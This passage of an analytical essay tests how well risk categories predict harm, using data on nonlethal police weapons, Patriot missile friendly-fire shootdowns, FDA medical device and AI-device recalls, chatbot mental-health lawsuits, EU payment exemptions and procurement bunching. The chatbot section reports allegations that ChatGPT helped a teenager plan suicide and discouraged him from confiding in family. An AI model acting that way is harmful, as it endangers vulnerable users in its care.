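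The study is better evidence that officers break the rules meant to keep these weapons nonlethal. In 264 of the incidents, officers used a weapon in a prohibited way, such as by firing projectiles at people's heads or releasing tear gas in an enclosed space.

### Deaths per round in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has unusually good records of how many rounds its security forces fired. The table uses those records and a smaller American count of bean bag rounds that Andrew cites.

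| Projectile | Rounds fired | Deaths | Rounds per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bullets, Northern Ireland, 1970–1975 | 55,834 | 3 | 18,611 |
| Plastic bullets, Northern Ireland, 1973–1998 | 68,995 | 14 | 4,928 |
| Bean bags, 106 US police agencies, to May 2001 | 623 | 4 | 156 |

Plastic bullets replaced rubber ones and were meant to be safer. British Irish Rights Watch's *Plastic Bullets* (2005) calls them more than four times as deadly, although its figures give a ratio of 3.8. Plastic bullets caused 14 of the 17 deaths. Chance could have played a part with so few deaths, but if the two types had been equally deadly per round, the probability of plastic bullets causing 14 or more would have been only about 2%.

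The difference probably comes from how the bullets hit. Rubber bullets tumbled in flight and often missed the target. Plastic bullets were harder and more accurate, and tended to strike end-on, concentrating the force on a smaller area. According to Andrew's summary, a 1983 comparison by Rocke in *The Lancet* found that plastic bullets were more lethal when they hit the skull, while rubber bullets hit more people in the face and bruised more lungs. Metress (1987), in *The Anatomy of Plastic Bullet Damage and Crowd Control*, also concluded that the plastic bullet was more dangerous. Officials continued to describe the weapon as nonlethal after the change from rubber to plastic.

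The way soldiers and police officers fired the bullets also affected the harm. The guidelines for plastic bullets recommended a distance of at least 20 yards and told users to aim at the lower body. British Irish Rights Watch gives the firing distance for 13 of the 17 deaths, and in 11 of those the shot came from 20 yards or less. All 14 people killed by plastic bullets had been hit in the head or chest. Eight of the 17 victims were children, according to Melaugh's *List of People Killed by 'Rubber' and 'Plastic' Bullets*.

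Even the number of deaths depends on whether indirect deaths are included. The government told Parliament in 1998 that there had been 16 deaths. Declassified UK also counts 16 people killed by the bullets, plus a seventeenth who was hit and then died from a fall. The Pentagon's measure of injury risk is ambiguous in the same way.

Security forces in Northern Ireland fired about 13,900 plastic bullets between 1990 and November 1998, and none killed anyone. At the average death rate per bullet, about three people would have died, and the chance of no deaths was about 6%. This is weak evidence that the weapon or its use had become safer, or that medical treatment had improved. British Irish Rights Watch doubts this, pointing to a week in July 1996 when security forces fired 8,165 rounds and doctors at six hospitals treated 155 people. Of those, 42 had to stay in the hospital and three needed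 intensive care.

Official injury counts were much less reliable than the counts of rounds. An inspection of the police found 20 injuries for the first eight months of 1996. A police table in Hansard (1997) gives 73 for the whole year, less than half the number the doctors saw in one week. Dividing the injury count in police figures by the number of rounds would have made plastic bullets seem far safer than they were.

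The bean bag figures are the least certain in the table because they are based on only four deaths. American officers often fire bean bags at one person from a few yards away, so a larger share of the rounds probably hit someone than in a riot. Even so, the number of rounds per death varies by a factor of more than 100 among three kinds of ammunition that all count as nonlethal.

### Deaths after Tasers and restraint

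The United States has no comparable count of Taser use, but reporters have tried to count the deaths. Reuters (2017) searched court records, police reports and news stories from 1983 to July 2017 and found 1,005 people who died after police used a Taser on them. Reporters included a case only if they could identify the victim and confirm that an officer had used the weapon. They left out nearly all cases in which police also shot the person with a gun. By the end of 2018, the total had risen to 1,081, according to Reuters' *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations* (2020).

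The number of deaths attributed to Tasers depends on the standard of proof. The records include 1,005 deaths after a Taser shock, but many of these people were also struggling with several officers, had taken drugs or had a heart condition, and some might have died without the shock. Reuters obtained official rulings on the cause of 712 of the deaths, and 153 of them (21%) named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor, usually along with others. The manufacturer accepted responsibility for only 24 deaths, all from secondary injuries such as falls or fires.

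The Associated Press counted 1,036 deaths from 2012 through 2021 after police used force that isn't supposed to kill. Each case involved at least one kind of force beyond handcuffs, and the count excludes shootings and car chases. *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) describes about 7,000 requests for public records, which produced more than 200,000 pages. The reporters are sure they missed some deaths. About 100 more cases looked likely, but the reporters lacked the documents to confirm them. Access to records also varied so much between states that the city of Philadelphia had one confirmed death, the same number as Philadelphia, Mississippi, a town of 7,000 people.

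The AP and Reuters counts overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. According to Dunklin's *Key findings from AP's investigation into police force*, medical officials found that the police had caused or contributed to about half of the deaths in the AP count. In many other cases, the official findings did not mention significant force, so the true share could be higher or lower than half. Medical examiners also apply different standards when deciding whether force contributed to a death.

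Holding people face down and using Tasers were the two most common kinds of force in the AP's cases. Holding someone down doesn't require a weapon, so a rule that sorts police force by weapon would probably put it in the mildest category. But an officer's weight on someone's back can stop them from breathing. Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens found that most breaches of safety guidelines involved pinning people face down in this way or shocking them repeatedly. "Taser use" covers both a single five-second shock and a dozen shocks during a struggle, though a dozen shocks is much further from the conditions in which researchers have tested the weapon.

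### Healthy volunteers and ordinary arrests

*Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found no evidence linking Taser shocks to adverse health outcomes. But most of the participants were healthy and fit, and many were police officers. In 30 of the studies, the shocks lasted no more than 15 seconds in total, and researchers often attached clips to the volunteers instead of firing darts at them. The manufacturer at least partly funded 17 of the studies.

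More than half of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. If none of 30 people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The volunteers also differed from the people who died. Of 1,028 people in the Reuters count of deaths, 643 were drunk or had taken drugs and 245 had heart conditions, according to Euronews' *Over half US Taser deaths were vulnerable individuals says report* (2018). One study included patients with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators, but only four. Baliatsas and colleagues think the evidence is unlikely to represent real arrests.

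Doctors' reports on individual patients have the opposite bias, since doctors write up unusual injuries. *Health impact of electric discharge weapons* (2024) reviewed 71 such studies and found harm ranging from minor wounds to fatal conditions. The darts caused some injuries, and others came from falls or from fires when a spark ignited fuel. Heart problems were reported most often, but researchers still disagree about whether the shocks caused them.

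Following everyone the police shock during a given period gives a better estimate of the risk. Bozeman and colleagues (2009) did this for 1,201 people in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons*. Three people (0.25%) had significant injuries, two of them head injuries from falls. Two others died in custody, though medical examiners did not blame the Taser for either death. These were ordinary suspects, so the results apply better to police work than those of a test on volunteers. But 1,201 people are too few to rule out a death rate of one in 500.

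Tasers can also make arrests safer. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009), in *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events*, analyzed 24,380 cases from 12 US police departments. After allowing for differences between the cases, they found that suspects and officers were less likely to be hurt when police used a Taser. In two departments with monthly records, injury rates fell by 25% to 62% after officers received Tasers.

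Departments may have changed their training or policies at the same time, but the explanation is plausible. The usual alternative to a Taser is a fight, in which people break bones and hit their heads. An officer who wrestles a suspect to the ground because that sounds milder than using a weapon may do more harm than the Taser would have.

### The Moscow theater siege

In October 2002, about 40 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater and threatened to blow up the building. On the third day, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into the hall, stormed it and killed the militants. The European Court of Human Rights later recorded that more than 730 hostages went free and 125, or about 15%, died after exposure to the gas. The early estimate was 17%.

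Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, an opioid, and that such compounds were not lethal in themselves. British government scientists (Riches et al., 2012) found traces of two related opioids, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing and in urine. Both drugs slow breathing, and the Russian forces could not adjust the dose for a child or someone sitting near a vent.

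The rescue made this much worse. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the court criticized the late start of the evacuation, poor coordination between services, and the lack of medical treatment and equipment at the scene. Medical teams did not know in advance which drug would be used. Rescuers laid some unconscious people on their backs, a position in which the tongue or vomit can block the airway. Naloxone can reverse the effects of opioids, but it has to reach the patient quickly.

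The court found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning and carrying out the rescue badly. It did not find the decision to use the gas unlawful, because the militants posed a real threat to everyone in the building and the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue worked. The finding on the gas seems reasonable, since an assault without it might have killed far more people.

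No one can say how many of the 125 would have lived with prompt treatment, partly because Russia never published the exact formula or dose. But a dose that would put one person to sleep for an hour could kill another if nobody turned that person onto their side.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Pentagon's rules also treat some lethal weapons leniently if they defend people against materiel targets. The Patriot air defense system, which fires at aircraft and missiles, is a good test of this category. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine years before the Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard them.

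The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies a threat and an operator must approve the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), one shootdown happened in each mode.

On March 23, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Believing that a missile was coming for them, they approved the launch, which killed both airmen.

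The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world rather than the threat in Iraq. The battery also lacked its usual communications, so it had a poorer picture of the aircraft nearby. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms.

On April 2, another battery detected what seemed to be a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the officer in charge ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In a third incident, on March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot took it for an enemy radar and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt.

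The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot had operated too automatically for the conditions in Iraq. The design suited an attack by many missiles at once, but Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

It also pointed out that the system had millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and around 60 Patriot units could observe them. The Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of the 11 targets in these engagements were friendly aircraft.

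Limiting a system to materiel targets offers little protection here, because aircraft are also materiel. Even a limit to uncrewed missiles would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the system had classified their aircraft as a missile. The operator who approved the launch relied on the same mistaken classification.

### Drones and turrets with nonlethal weapons

Remote-controlled nonlethal weapons are newer, and there is much less evidence about them. According to Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, Israeli forces were the first to use drones to deploy crowd-control weapons, against protesters in Gaza. As of 2023, Physicians for Human Rights knew of no other country whose forces had fired such weapons from drones, although many countries had bought the technology.

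In 2022, the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. Smart Shooter made the turret, which could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The system can track a target, but a soldier decides whether to fire.

In June of the same year, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for a drone that could fire a Taser at an attacker in a school. Human operators would have decided whether to fire. Most of the company's AI ethics board had already opposed a limited police trial of such drones. Nine of its members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

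Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since developed drones for schools that carry pepper spray and can ram an attacker. Its pilots fly them remotely, and Florida lawmakers approved money for a trial in 2025. Shootings are so rare at any one school that a trial could last for years without showing how the drones perform in one.

Published injury rates for these systems do not seem to exist. Data on handheld weapons are a poor substitute, because the distance, the angle and the operator's view differ. Someone firing a sponge-tipped bullet from street level can aim at the legs, but a bullet fired from above might hit the head. Physicians for Human Rights worries that distant operators will judge the situation less well. But an operator who is in no danger has more time and less reason to fire in a panic. A log of every shot and the injuries that followed would help settle this, and a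 remote-controlled system could easily record the shots.

### How the risk compares with police guns

US police shot and injured about 1,769 people a year from 2015 to 2020, and 55% of them, or more than 900 a year, died (Ward and colleagues, 2024, *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police in the United States*). The AP counted about 104 deaths a year after other kinds of force.

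The difference is much larger per use. According to the medical examiners, none of the 1,201 people in the study by Bozeman and colleagues died from the Taser. The upper 95% confidence limit on the death rate is therefore 0.25%, about 1/220 of the rate for people the police shoot. In this sense, "nonlethal" describes a Taser well, and even the worst figures for rubber bullets and bean bags are far below those for guns. The label is a poor guide to lasting injuries, however, because a weapon that rarely kills can still blind people.

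Whether Tasers save lives depends on how often officers use them instead of guns. *Relation of Taser (electrical stun gun) deployment to increase in in-custody sudden deaths* (Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2009) studied California police departments before and after they adopted Tasers. Sudden deaths in custody without a shooting rose about sixfold in the first full year, and deaths from police guns roughly doubled. Both then returned to their earlier levels, so there was no lasting fall in gun deaths. The temporary rise may have had causes other than Tasers.

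If a Taser killed 0.25% of the people it hit, 220 uses would cause as many deaths as one police shooting. To tell whether its Tasers save lives, a department would need to know how often it uses them and how many shootings they prevent. Reuters found that no US government agency tracks how often police use Tasers.

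## Recalls and injuries from medical devices in the lower classes

Harm from medical devices is much better documented than harm from Tasers. The FDA receives two to four million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving devices. But it usually doesn't know how often people used a device without trouble, so the reports alone can't show which devices are dangerous.

### A Class I recall is the gravest kind

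The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite direction from devices. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, pose the least risk, but a Class I recall is the most severe kind, for a defect that has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A Class III recall is for a defect that probably won't hurt anyone, such as a wrong expiration date on a package.

A recall is Class II if the defect may cause temporary or reversible harm, or if it has only a remote chance of causing serious harm. A defect likely to cause a rash can therefore get the same label as one very unlikely to cause a death.

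In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Of these, 3,468 (88%) were in Class II, 350 (9%) in Class I and 116 (3%) in Class III. A recall doesn't always remove a device from use, because the manufacturer may only need to correct the device's software.

Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of these recalls, and the FDA hasn't ordered a recall since 1992. The record therefore depends heavily on what companies notice and report. In one case, an FDA inspector found that a blanket for treating hypothermia had burned patients and that the manufacturer hadn't reported the burns, though the law required it to. The company recalled the blanket more than a year after the inspection began to uncover the problem.

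Some harmful devices are never recalled. Bayer, for example, withdrew Essure, a permanent birth control implant, without a recall. The recall class can also be a poor guide to total harm. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, point out that a metal hip implant with only a Class II recall did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall.

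The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's incident reports to calculate rates of harm or compare devices. Many incidents go unreported, nobody has to verify that the device was the cause, and the reports don't show how often people use each device.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports on devices that use AI. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of the reports, perhaps only because their manufacturers were diligent about reporting. None gave the location of the event. Two were classified as deaths, but one death was unrelated to the device, according to the text of the report, and the other report gave no indication that the device was involved.

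In March 2026, the FDA launched a system that was due to replace MAUDE in May and publish reports in real time. Faster publication will help people spot clusters of injuries, but it won't provide the missing data on how many times each device was used.

### Which route has more recalls per device

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. Eighty of the devices (71%) had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires similarity to an existing device. Eight (7%) were exempt from review, and 21 (19%) had gone through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. The researchers concluded that the process needed reform. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls "should be kept in perspective" because they involved a small number of the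 devices cleared.

Far more devices go through 510(k) clearance than through premarket approval. According to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, the FDA cleared roughly 12,000 510(k) submissions from 2003 to 2007 and gave original premarket approval to about 170. Approved devices were a little over 1% of the total but had 19% of the most serious recalls. The recall and authorization figures don't cover exactly the same years, and some recalled devices were older, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

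Dubin and colleagues made the comparison properly by following every device authorized from 2008 through 2017 until the end of 2019.

| Route | Devices | Devices recalled | Devices with a Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After adjustment for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of any recall and 7.3 times the rate of a Class I recall. Device class therefore seems to predict danger, even though 93% of the devices with a Class I recall came through the easier route to market. As in Rose's pattern, many products at a small risk produced most of the cases.

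The size of the difference depends on what counts as one device. When a manufacturer significantly changes a 510(k) device, it needs a new clearance, so the changed version counts as another device. When a manufacturer changes a device with premarket approval, it files a supplement, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) found 10,766 supplements for 373 approved devices, or about 29 each. Devices with more supplements were more likely to have a recall.

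Counting every supplement as a device can reverse the result. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval over nine years and found that 510(k) devices were twice as likely to have a Class I recall. Dubin and colleagues suspect that this count included supplements. Many supplements only change a label, so counting them all makes approved devices look too safe, but counting none treats a pacemaker redesigned several times as a single product. The true difference is probably smaller than 7.3, but it would be surprising if devices in the higher-risk class were safer.

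Some of the difference may also come from closer monitoring. Regulators more often require studies of approved devices after they go on sale, and a manufacturer that looks for defects will find more of them.

### Large differences within one route

The route predicts recalls less well than the averages suggest, because recall rates vary widely by specialty within a route. In the study by Dubin and colleagues, 16.1% of 510(k) devices for radiology had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those for physical medicine. The relative difference is larger for Class I recalls, which affected about 3.4% of 510(k) devices for anesthesia and 0.1% of those for orthopedics. That ratio of about 30 is much larger than the ratio of about seven between the two routes. The rate for anesthesia devices is also closer to the average for premarket approval than to the 510(k) average.

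It makes sense that orthopedic devices have few Class I recalls, because a defective bone screw usually gives doctors time to act, while a breathing tube that fails during surgery can kill a patient in minutes. But having few Class I recalls doesn't mean orthopedic devices do little harm, since they can still cause lasting damage, as the metal hip implant did.

A newer study gives similar overall figures. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) covers 48,376 devices that received 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2023. Manufacturers recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of the others.

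The FDA has also put some devices through a lighter review than their class called for. In the 2011 study, 13 of the 80 recalled devices with 510(k) clearance were in Class III, the class meant for premarket approval. These devices were correctly classified as able to cause serious harm, but they didn't get the review meant for that class.

### Recalls of devices that use AI

Nearly all medical devices that use AI come through 510(k) clearance, so their recalls can't be used to judge how well the classes work. But they do show what happens when a new technology is cleared through a process that often requires no testing on patients.

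In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Devices recalled for the same fault counted as separate events, so there were fewer than 182 distinct faults. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44.

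About 43% of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the figure for all 510(k) devices. Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The comparison adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

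Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled. Of the 903 devices they studied, 43 were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that a typical device without a study had a 4.9% chance of a recall in its first year, compared with 3.7% for one with a study. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely.

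Hardware may explain part of the discrepancy. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this. A scanner can be recalled for a loose cable, which a clinical study of its AI wouldn't have caught. Requiring clinical studies may still be a good idea, but the evidence that it would prevent many recalls is fairly weak.

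Ren and colleagues also found reports of usage problems, where people didn't use the device as the manufacturer expected, for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Regulators assign a device's class before they can see how people use it in practice.

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, there were eight reports of malfunctions and injuries before the manufacturer added AI and 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

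Reuters could not verify these allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and such reports can't prove more than that. Reports could have risen because the AI made the system worse, because surgeons used it in many more operations, or because they became more likely to report problems. Knowing the number of operations before and after the AI was added would help separate these explanations.

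*From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 review, found no estimate of how often encounters with medical AI harm patients.

### From a false glucose reading to an injury

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the skin that estimates blood sugar and sends the number to a phone or reader. Early versions went through premarket approval. In 2018, the FDA put a new type, designed to share data with other devices such as insulin pumps, in Class II.

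On November 24, 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give readings that were too low. The Libre 3 had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by November 14. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of January 7, 2026. In February, the FDA announced that it had classified the recall as Class I.

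The sensor can't inject or withhold anything by itself, so the harm takes several steps. Suppose a woman with diabetes has a blood sugar of 250 milligrams per deciliter, which is too high, but her sensor shows 65, which is too low.

1. She believes she is in danger of fainting, so she drinks some juice and skips her next dose of insulin.
2. The juice raises her blood sugar further, and without the insulin it stays high.
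3. The sensor still shows a low number, so she does the same thing again.
4. After many hours without enough insulin, her blood can become dangerously acidic, which can kill her without treatment.

A patient could catch a wrong glucose reading by pricking her finger and testing the blood, as the FDA advises when a reading doesn't match the symptoms. But the manufacturer sells the sensor as a replacement for most finger-prick tests, and patients who trust it have little reason to check. If the sensor controls an insulin pump, the pump may reduce the dose without any decision by the patient.

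The figures are reports of harm associated with the sensors, not findings that the sensors caused each injury. All seven deaths happened outside the United States, so the injury count includes other countries. About three million of the affected sensors went to US customers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. Dividing the 860 serious injuries by that US count gives about one per 3,500 sensors, which is higher than the true rate by an amount these figures can't show.

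### Class as a measure of control

Regulators can reasonably argue that the sensors belonged in Class II despite the recall, because even a potentially fatal device belongs there if special controls can make it reasonably safe. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022), which wrote the 2018 decision into the regulations, lists wrong treatment after a false reading as the first risk. It requires a clinical study in which no reading below 70 corresponds to a true blood sugar above 180, the kind of error in the example. Manufacturers must also have factory controls to ensure that the sensors they sell meet the accuracy specifications.

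Abbott attributed the false readings to a manufacturing issue, so the failure was probably in the factory's controls. Premarket approval includes a factory inspection, but that might not have prevented a fault that arose in later production. The lower class also has benefits that don't appear in recall data. New sensors in that class reach the market faster, and a patient without one may sleep through a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

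The reply does imply that placing a device in Class II is partly a prediction that the controls will work. If they fail, the device can cause harm as severe as that from a Class III device.

### Chatbots and mental health

General chatbots such as ChatGPT are outside the device classes because their makers don't sell them to diagnose or treat illness. But people with depression confide in them, and the makers don't have to report injuries to the FDA. Much of the public record of these injuries therefore comes from lawsuits.

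In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but at that stage a court assumes the allegations are true. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

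The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death, and says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give harmful advice in another.

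OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and some might live because of something it told them, so a few lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides. A company can still learn from a lawsuit how a particular conversation went wrong, and can fix a dangerous response without knowing how common it is.

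US regulators have mostly acted outside the device rules. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. In September, as part of an inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In November, an FDA advisory committee discussed chatbots intended to treat mental illness.

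California passed a law in October 2025 that requires companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, the companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give the state its first regular count, but a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the chatbots have become better at detecting them.

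## Payments, contracts and losses near a money threshold

Payment companies in the European Union have to report the total value of payments as well as the value of fraud, so the rate of fraud can be calculated. Reports on medical devices lack the totals needed to calculate a rate of harm. Payments also have the clearest dividing line, because engineers can disagree about whether a deletion is reversible but not about whether a payment is under €30. Small payments are therefore a good test of how well a category predicts harm when everyone applies it the same way.

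### How the EU exempts small payments

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for an electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment companies skip this check for remote payments, such as online purchases, of up to €30. The customer's earlier remote payments since the last check must also total no more than €100 or number no more than five, and a company needs to apply only one of these two limits. For contactless payments in shops, the maximum is €50, and the earlier contactless payments must total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

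The EU's Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a replacement law on October 29, 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* explains that the new law keeps strong authentication and gives more detail on exemptions, including the one for low-value payments. The software company Finologee says most of the law will apply only 21 months after it enters into force.

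The running limit deals with small harms that add up. Without it, a thief with somebody's card details could make a hundred payments of €30. With the €100 limit, the thief can take at most €130 between checks, because the limit counts only earlier payments and the next one can add €30. The limit of five earlier payments, read literally, would allow a sixth, for a total of €180. But the limit applies to each customer separately, so someone with the details of 1,000 cards could still take €130,000. The count also restarts whenever the real customer passes a check.

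Another exemption covers larger remote payments, up to €500, that the payment company judges to be low-risk after checking for warning signs such as unusual spending or an unexpected location. The company can use this exemption only while its fraud rate is at or below a reference rate. If its fraud rate is above the reference rate for two quarters in a row, the company must stop using the exemption until the rate has been at or below the reference rate for a quarter.

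This tier is unusual because it depends on measured harm as well as expected harm. But the fraud rate covers all the company's remote payments of that type, including authenticated ones, so a company could have a lot of fraud among its exempt payments and still qualify.

### Fraud rates by exemption

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish fraud rates for each exemption. The table uses their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) and covers card payments without strong authentication. Each range spans the rates for the two halves of 2024.

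| Reason for skipping authentication | Fraud as a share of payment value |
|---|---|
| Contactless, low value | 0.00% |
| Remote, low value | 0.10–0.11% |
| Remote, judged low-risk | 0.08–0.09% |
| Remote, payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.02–0.03% |
| Remote, recurring payment | 0.13–0.14% |
| Remote, started by the merchant under an earlier agreement | 0.12–0.15% |

The two low-value categories both have a strict maximum, yet their fraud rates differ by a factor of about 20 or more. The way the customer pays seems to matter much more than the amount. To make a contactless payment, a thief needs the card itself or a phone linked to it, but stolen details are enough to buy something online. The fraud rate for cards was also about 17 times higher when the payee was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments.

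A small amount does not indicate that a payment is honest. Low-value remote payments lost a slightly larger share of their value to fraud than remote card payments in general, which lost 0.091%. They also lost a slightly larger share than the low-risk payments, which can be for much higher amounts. The EBA and ECB suspect that some fraudsters keep payments small to avoid authentication. This is consistent with the figures, but the general rate includes authenticated payments, where fraud is harder, so the lack of authentication on low-value payments could by itself explain why they lost more than the general rate.

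The amount of a payment predicts how much a fraud will cost. At these rates, the expected loss is about 3 cents on a €30 payment and about 43 cents on a low-risk payment of €500. Saving customers from having to find their phone and type in a code is probably worth 3 cents. The company that skips the check is liable for unauthorized payments, so it has a reason to be careful.

Authentication can't help much when a customer has been fooled, because the real account holder can pass the check. In 2024, about 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers came from payers who had been manipulated into sending the money. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, compared with €76 for a fraudulent card payment, and customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfers.

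Authenticated transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones. Many exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts, and fraudsters prefer the larger payments that usually need authentication, so the EBA and ECB don't take the higher rate to mean that authentication is ineffective.

### Contracts just below the line

People other than fraudsters also respond to thresholds. In July 2006, the Czech Republic allowed public bodies to skip open competition for contracts below certain values and instead invite at least five firms of their choice. Eligibility depended on a contract's anticipated value, which officials estimated themselves before the bidding.

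Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) used this reform to study how officials respond to a threshold. It found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, especially for construction and services. The following figures come from an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), and may differ somewhat from the published ones. The draft covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010 and groups them into bands of 250,000 koruna (about $12,500). After the reform, the number of contracts in the last band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services.

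The bunching stayed at the legal threshold between 2007 and 2010 even though construction prices changed, which suggests that it didn't arise because public bodies needed more projects of about that size. The draft estimates that officials had manipulated the values of about 11% of the contracts they awarded through the new procedure.

Some of this manipulation may have been harmless. An official who lowers an estimate to avoid months of paperwork could even save public money. However, the manipulated contracts were about three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. Hidden ownership is unlikely to make a firm better at the work, so some officials were probably favoring firms they had ties to. The evidence is indirect and doesn't prove corruption in any particular contract.

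Economists have also studied bunching below procurement thresholds in Hungary and the United States, according to VoxEU. Italy's rules are unusually strict, and economists writing in VoxEU suggest that getting around them might improve the quality of procurement as well as increase abuse.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that officials in Colombia manipulated contracts either by reducing a contract's value or by dividing it into smaller contracts. A running limit like the one for payments can address divided contracts if somebody recognizes that the parts belong together, but it doesn't address a single contract whose value was reduced.

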